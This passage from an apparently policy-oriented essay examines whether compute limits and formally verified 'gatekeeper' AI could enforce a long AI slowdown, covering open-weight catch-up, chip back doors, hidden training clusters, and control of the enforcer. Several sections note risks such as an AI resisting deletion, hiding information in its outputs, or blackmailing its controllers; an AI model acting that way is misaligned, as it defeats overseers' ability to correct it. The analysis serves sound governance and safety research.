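Still, those agents run on chips, and so do the experiments they design. If research needs a lot of computing power, monitors in the data centres can restrict it without inspecting the research itself. Davidson thinks the recent doubling of speed at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this idea, that extra research effort doesn't help at all when computing power is short. He still finds it plausible that shortages will matter later. Under a treaty they would matter sooner, because inspectors would restrict the supply.

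### How many developers a limit has to cover

A few companies lead AI development, but others are not far behind. Some release open-weight models, which anybody can download, run and modify. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A month later, the model ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones.

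The gap gives a rough idea of how long a slowdown among the leaders alone could last. If the followers are six months behind and continue at the same speed, they reach the leaders' old position in six months. The leaders must then either restart or accept being overtaken. They may have a little longer, because followers learn from the leaders' products and publications and would probably slow down without new ones, but even a generous allowance for this leaves the total far short of ten years.

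Some capable models also took surprisingly little computation to train. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, only four or five times the treaty's limit. Both are open-weight models that were near the frontier in 2025. If algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed by two-thirds a year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the treaty's limit after about 15 months.

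A limit also tends to narrow the gap between developers. While the leaders wait at the limit, others can keep improving until they reach it, so each year more developers could cross it with one more training run. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each party whose cooperation is essential has an independent 2% chance of breaking away each year. An agreement between two such parties would have a 67% chance of lasting ten years, and an agreement among five would have a 36% chance.

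But the relevant parties can be countries rather than companies. If American law binds every American developer, the United States counts as one party no matter how many laboratories it has, and the same goes for China. This is a strong reason to prefer law to voluntary promises for limits that must last longer than a few months.

Governments can stop Moonshot from training a successor to its current model, but they can't collect every copy that has already been downloaded. This doesn't matter much for a slowdown while open models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, but once one is strong enough, it matters more than any limit on new training. An agreement is therefore much easier to make effective if it starts before that point than if it starts a year after.

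### Evidence that would change the answer

Limiting a small number of companies for about a year looks achievable with laws and inspectors that already exist or could soon be in place. The 2026 cases are at least consistent with this. They don't show whether a ten-year limit that also binds China could hold, because nobody has tried such a limit, even for a month.

The most informative test would be an attempt to break a training pause that covered both countries and placed inspectors in their data centres. A year with no detected violations would be encouraging but ambiguous, because inspectors may have missed something. If they caught a secret training run and the government responsible shut it down, the estimate of the yearly risk should fall a lot. If the government refused and the agreement survived only on paper, supporters of a long slowdown would have to explain why the next breach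 would go differently.

The effect of algorithms is easier to measure, and laboratories could start now. Once a year, each could train a model with exactly 10²⁴ operations and the best methods it knows, including reinforcement learning, and let outside evaluators test the model. If each year's model were only slightly better than the last, a fixed computing limit could last long. If the models improved as fast as unrestricted ones, the limit would fail within a few years unless the research restrictions worked. Davidson has asked companies to publish related data on how much their new methods help at different scales.

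It is also unclear whether followers would keep improving as quickly if the leaders stopped, because OpenAI's pauses were too short to tell. If the leading American companies stopped for six months and the best open-weight models improved as much as before, a slowdown would have to include open-weight developers from the start. If open-weight progress also slowed, governments could begin with a small group of developers and have some time to bring in the others.

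In Europe, evidence on whether interim limits can hold may come from legal cases. If the Commission opens its investigations and the courts agree that the AI Act covers accidents during internal testing, regulators in one large market will have standing power over unreleased models. If the research exemption protects such testing, legislators will have to amend the Act before it can support a slowdown, and that could take years.

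## Would a finished gatekeeper restrain developers who do not use it?

A gatekeeper checks only its own user's AI, so even if interim limits last until one is finished, it would not by itself restrain developers who never install it. That gap could be closed by chips that run only proven code, safe systems so useful that everybody adopts them, or a verified AI that actively defends people against dangerous ones. Each of these would require some other form of enforcement to be in place already.

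### Chips that refuse unproven code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro expect the enforcement of AI safety standards to be fully automated. If a chip can't run unproven code, no court is needed to stop its user from running a forbidden program, because the program won't start. But the chip's manufacturer could leave out the proof checker, and only the legal mandate that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would prevent that. Their hardware therefore moves ordinary enforcement from thousands of AI users to a few factories. Inspectors could watch these much more easily, but the chips will restrain users only if the law first works on the manufacturers.

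Enforcement would require close oversight of chip manufacturing. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip's circuits. A rare instruction charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A corrupt manufacturer could use this to let favoured customers skip the proof check, even though the proof about the chip's official design would still be correct. Tegmark and Omohundro want secure manufacturing, a record of where each chip has been, and designs that make such flaws visible to inspectors.

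An owner could also open the chip after buying it. The proposed defence is a set of sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's cryptographic keys, which makes the chip useless. A determined attacker can still destroy the chip, but then it can't be used to train anything. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that saboteurs could trigger the same mechanism to disable other people's machines.

The mandate might also have to extend beyond data centres to phones. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro said that government regulation is simpler if powerful AI needs a trillion-dollar data centre. But he thought recent results suggested that even tiny models running on phones might be able to cause harm.

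### Safe systems that people would choose anyway

Companies might adopt gatekeepers without being forced to. ARIA hoped that a gatekeeper would let businesses use frontier AI where reliability matters, beyond fields like entertainment and advertising. Dalrymple wanted the first demonstration in an area where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, such as electricity, clinical trials or mobile networks. A grid operator might not use a powerful AI without a guarantee, so it would be paying partly for the guarantee.

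Dalrymple and colleagues point out that reusing world models and specifications would also make verification cheaper over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model and specification for one industry cost £100 million, verifying each new AI costs another £1 million, and thoroughly testing each AI instead costs £5 million. Verification becomes cheaper overall after 25 AIs. But a developer who does neither pays nothing, so although reuse helps verification compete with thorough testing, it gives careless developers little reason to verify.

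Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that verified tools would win on performance. He likes formal verification and maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, but he expects machine learning to stay ahead of explicitly written software at the things machine learning does best. He also thinks it is hard to keep an AI as a mere tool, because a user can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot.

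Omohundro replies that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a neural network can search for solutions by any method as long as it also provides a proof that a gatekeeper can check. This is a good answer wherever people can specify exactly what they want. But it doesn't resolve the circularity objection, because a developer who wants an unrestricted agent can still build one without the gatekeeper.

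A more serious limit is that the most worrying developers work in areas where gatekeepers fit badly. Ammann thinks the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains, but she doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. The leading AI companies sell general-purpose assistants, and they could go on working as they do now even if every power company in the world adopted a gatekeeper. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains to show that the method is feasible, and about frontier AI to show that it is important. He admits that these are often different advocates, but a plan for restraining frontier developers needs both claims to be true of the same systems.

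Adopting gatekeepers also affects how people use AI, while a slowdown has to limit training. A company could sell a verified grid controller while training an unrestricted model. To prevent that, its customers or the government would have to make the sale depend on what else the company was doing. Widespread adoption would make such a rule easier to pass, since companies that already used gatekeepers would have less reason to oppose it, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

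### A verified AI that fights rogue ones

Ammann expects safeguarded AI to matter strategically mainly because it can help secure critical infrastructure. That would limit the damage from a careless developer's AI, but the developer could continue their work. To stop the developer, an AI would have to act against them, such as by disabling their chips.

The safety specifications in these plans tend to forbid acting against unwilling developers. Dalrymple's specification for the grid, for example, gives the AI no credit for harm it prevents. If a defensive AI shut down a data centre that was training a dangerous model, and a hospital kept its records in the same building, the AI could violate its specification because the harm to the hospital would count and the harm prevented would not. Kolly and Segerie describe another of Dalrymple's ideas, to define harm partly as crossing the boundaries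 of people and other existing entities. An AI that stopped an unwilling developer would cross that developer's boundaries on purpose.

Somebody would therefore have to write an exception specifying when the AI may intervene, against whom, and how much harm to bystanders is acceptable. A proof could show that the AI kept to the exception, but not that the exception was fair.

The defender would also need to match its opponents. Ammann says guaranteed safe AI is meant for a limited band of capability. AI in this band could greatly help criminals or terrorists cause large-scale harm, but it couldn't discover and exploit new physical principles just by computing. A rogue AI above the band might use physics that is missing from the defender's world model, and then a proof based on that model would no longer protect anyone. So somebody else has to keep every developer below the top of the band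 until the defender is ready, and possibly afterwards.

The defender would also be hard to contain. A very capable AI could hide something dangerous in an apparently harmless solution. Ammann would therefore demand a proof that the solution is correct and that no other solution is. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys one bit of information. But a defender usually has many acceptable moves. If it picks one of 1,000 countermeasures every second, each choice conveys about 10 bits, and a day's choices add up to about 860,000 bits. Where necessary, Ammann would accept a cap on the information instead of uniqueness, but the cap would have to be high for an AI that must react quickly.

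### Can anybody prove things about the physical world?

All of this assumes that a gatekeeper's guarantees hold outside the computer. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that in the near term they won't, at least for the most important threats. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of symbolic rules from which a computer could derive what will happen. Even if they did, a strong proof would also need detailed data about the initial state of the world.

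Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's software wouldn't make it fail. They didn't prove that it would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't crash the computer. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect verification wouldn't have reduced the other 80%.

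Biology is harder still. Dickson thinks that to prove a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He accepts that AI is getting better at finding proofs, but doubts that it will transform the modelling before superintelligence arrives, by which point it would be too late.

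Hatfield-Dodds has a related objection to the whole framework. He thinks splitting the problem into a world model, a specification and a verifier only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't happen.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. But she argues that a model can be vague as long as everything in it is true. If engineers can show that a machine will stay below 50 degrees, they may not need to know its exact temperature, either at the start or later. The guarantee can also be probabilistic. "There is at most a 1% chance that this component will exceed 15°C" is weaker than a proof that it never will, but much stronger than an estimate with no known margin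 of error. Dickson says advocates mostly want proofs that effectively guarantee a failure rate of zero. This fairly describes some passages by Tegmark and Omohundro, but the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly includes probabilistic bounds.

For viruses, Ammann suggests checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether the virus could get in. This would require modelling only a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius, not a whole body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Omohundro proposes a simpler approach, in which a biosafety board would list permitted DNA sequences and the synthesiser would refuse to make anything else. He says he and Tegmark never meant for a machine to work out which sequences are safe, although in their paper they imagine design software that requires proof that its products are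 safe for humans.

Both replies reduce what has to be proved. Ammann's check wouldn't catch a toxin that does its damage without entering a cell, and Omohundro's list is only as good as the board's judgement. That's a sensible trade for many purposes, but the gatekeeper then guarantees only a narrow property that experts have chosen, and they still have to establish that it is enough for safety.

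Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the paper on guaranteed safe AI and had declined to be a co-author, was not persuaded. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called the agenda "vaporware" and dismissed the idea that anyone could build models that are both reliably true and informative. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be between −90°C and 60°C is reliably true, but it doesn't help anyone plan electricity supply. He supports monitoring systems while they run, but thought this would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can reveal that it isn't.

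Omohundro also argues in the opposite direction, that a complex system with no proof of safety is probably unsafe and that powerful AI will find the holes. *Provably safe systems* supports this with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement that is true in every case the axioms allow has a proof. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anybody can find the proof, or that the axioms describe the actual machine. Omohundro's argument is a good reason to want proofs but gives little evidence that they will be available.

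Nearly two years after that exchange, developments in software support Ammann and Omohundro's position, as AI now produces proofs quickly and in enormous quantities. Nobody has yet met Hatfield-Dodds's challenge to provide a demonstration in the physical world, and ARIA has since cancelled the funding round that might have funded one on a power grid.

### Catching a forbidden training run

Viruses are a hard case for a gatekeeper. Detecting a forbidden training run should be much easier, and an enforcer would need to do it. Ammann gives the example of proving that a cluster of chips has not used more than an agreed number of operations. The limit might be 10²⁴ operations, as in the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted.

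The specification fits on one line and doesn't mention harm. The world model has to cover chips, counters and cables, but not cells or minds. Dickson's objection about incomplete science is weak here, because engineers design chips to follow exact rules.

Dickson's doubts about portability are more of a problem. An inspector would have to know that the machine in the room is the one the proof describes, with no extra wires or back doors. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication and special hardware to tie the proof to the machine, and she agrees that people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Dickson expects any such guarantee to need intensive, continuous physical inspection. The two positions are close in practice, since both involve people checking equipment on site.

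Hatfield-Dodds's objection is the most damaging. A certificate covers only declared clusters, but a government wants to know whether anyone anywhere exceeded the limit. A proof that nobody did would need a world model that includes every capable chip on Earth, and a proof based on an incomplete list would miss any hidden cluster.

Suppose a cheat uses hidden chips with probability *r* and declared chips otherwise. The meters on declared chips miss a violation with probability δ, and inspectors find a hidden cluster with probability *c*. The chance of catching the cheat is

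$$(1-r)(1-\delta)+rc.$$

Suppose *r* is 50% and *c* is 40%, both invented figures. The chance of catching a violation is 69.5% with ordinary meters that miss 1% of violations, and 70.0% with verified meters that miss 0.01%. Making the meters a hundred times more reliable therefore adds half a percentage point, while raising *c* from 40% to 60% adds ten. A cheat who knows that the meters are good will always use hidden chips, so the chance falls to 40% however good the meters are.

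Verified meters would still be useful, mainly because inspectors could spend less time at declared sites and more time looking for undeclared ones. A country might also accept meters more readily than visiting inspectors, since it could keep its computations secret. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors whose readings outsiders can trust. These could help at suspicious sites, but the host country would have to let somebody install them.

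Small errors also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee covering *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 per day, that lower bound is 96% over one year but only 69% over ten. People would need to keep checking and correcting the model of an enforcer that had to work for a decade.

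### Failure or redundancy

A gatekeeper seems to have no role in enforcing a slowdown, whether or not interim enforcement works. Researchers won't finish the gatekeeper in time if interim enforcement fails. If it succeeds, governments will already have inspectors, chip controls and laws that can stop developers, so they may not need a gatekeeper to do it.

The part about failure is mostly right, at least for a gatekeeper that covers AI in general. The part about success assumes that limits that have worked for a few years will keep working. They may stop working, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

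Suppose, using invented figures, that the limits have a 3% risk of collapsing in the first year and that this risk rises by three percentage points each year. They would have a 62% chance of lasting until researchers finish the gatekeeper at the end of year five. What happens after that depends on how much the gatekeeper helps.

| From year six | Risk of collapse each year | Chance that the limits last all ten years |
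|---|---|---|
| No gatekeeper | Rises from 18% to 30% | 16% |
| Gatekeeper that only helps with declared chips | 12% | 33% |
| Gatekeeper that also makes hidden chips hard to use | 3% | 53% |

In this example, the interim limits were good enough to protect the project, but the gatekeeper is still well worth having because it could take over as the limits weakened.

The handover would work only if the limits were weakening for technical reasons. If they were weakening because a new government had lost interest, that government would probably drop the hardware mandate too. A gatekeeper can take over much of the checking, but the state would still have to compel unwilling developers to use it. Governments would also have to start the handover while their limits were still strong, because new chips take years to replace old ones.

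A gatekeeper could instead serve as the test for lifting the limits, for example under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. A developer who wanted permission would bring a certificate to the regulators. One who refused to use a gatekeeper wouldn't get permission, and the inspectors already enforcing the limits would continue to do so. The gatekeeper would only have to check the systems that developers brought to it, which is what its designers mostly had in mind. A clear test might also help the limits last, because developers would know what had to happen before they were lifted.

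This is the best answer to the dilemma, but it gives the gatekeeper a much harder task than counting operations, which takalmost no world model. To show that a general-purpose AI is safe to release, the gatekeeper would need a model of nearly everything the AI might affect, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection would then apply in full. Governments would most like help with this decision, but the gatekeeper would be less trustworthy here than at counting operations, which simple verified meters could do.

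Governments could get around part of this by lifting the limits for one use at a time. They might allow a very powerful AI to run power grids once it was certified for that, and bar it from other uses. Ammann expects the approach to become general in roughly this way, through many narrow applications that share a workflow. General-purpose assistants would be among the last to qualify, if they ever did, and the companies that sell them would no doubt press for an easier test.

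### Who would control the enforcer?

An enforcer that could stop every dangerous AI could probably stop a lot of harmless ones too. Whoever controlled which chips were allowed to run could threaten any company or country that relied on them. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that AI could manipulate, bribe or blackmail any small group with that much power.

The proposal would use secure hardware to enforce the voting rules for changing what chips may do. A president can ignore a court ruling but couldn't override the hardware. The public couldn't override it either, so a mistake in the voting rules might be very hard to correct.

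Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, a 2022 plan he published as davidad, is the most detailed answer to the problem of control. Software would calculate how much each stakeholder stood to gain from each policy the AI might follow. It would then choose a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no alternative would make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. Stakeholders would receive reports on the chosen policy and on what would likely happen without it, then decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by a weighted majority vote.

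Pareto-optimality rules out wasteful policies but still allows unfair ones. Suppose one policy is worth 10 to bloc A and 1 to bloc B, and another is worth 6 to each. Both are Pareto-optimal. If the software maximises the weighted total, it picks the first policy whenever bloc A has more than five-ninths of the weight. Other bargaining rules would protect bloc B better, but somebody has to choose the rule as well as the weights. In the notes that Kolly and Segerie published, Dalrymple concedes that the plan needs a substantive answer about who gets the bargaining power, and mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. A developer outside the coalition might have no say in a policy meant to restrain it.

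The architecture also limits how long the AI acts before people can reconsider. Kolly and Segerie describe a top-level AI that might run for a week at a time, with narrow agents under it that might run for a minute. Developers would train the agents with rewards that turn negative if they run past the deadline. This works as a shutdown timer, but doesn't let people stop the agents on demand. Short periods also suit the safety specifications. Dalrymple was optimistic about finding rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, much as someone who knows nothing about music can protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. Kolly and Segerie thought it could be risky to depend on such partial rules for decades.

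People could also revert the system by deleting the top-level AI and going back to the modelling stage. Kolly and Segerie describe this as a remedy for bugs rather than for an AI with bad goals, which might resist. Deleting the AI wouldn't undo what it had already done.

Dalrymple has since marked the 2022 draft as largely outdated, and ARIA's programme treats these questions as open. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann asks which institutions could keep such powerful tools accountable and let people contest their use. Ammann also points out that a proof's value depends on the parties willing to act on it.

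Time limits and the option to revert create a problem when a gatekeeper AI is used to restrain others. If the stakeholders can't agree to renew the gatekeeper, or have to delete it because of a bug, the people it was restraining are free again. A coalition that wanted a real choice about switching it off would therefore have to keep its inspectors, export controls and laws in working order, even after the gatekeeper had taken over most of their work. These would serve as a backup, like the backup controller on a power grid.
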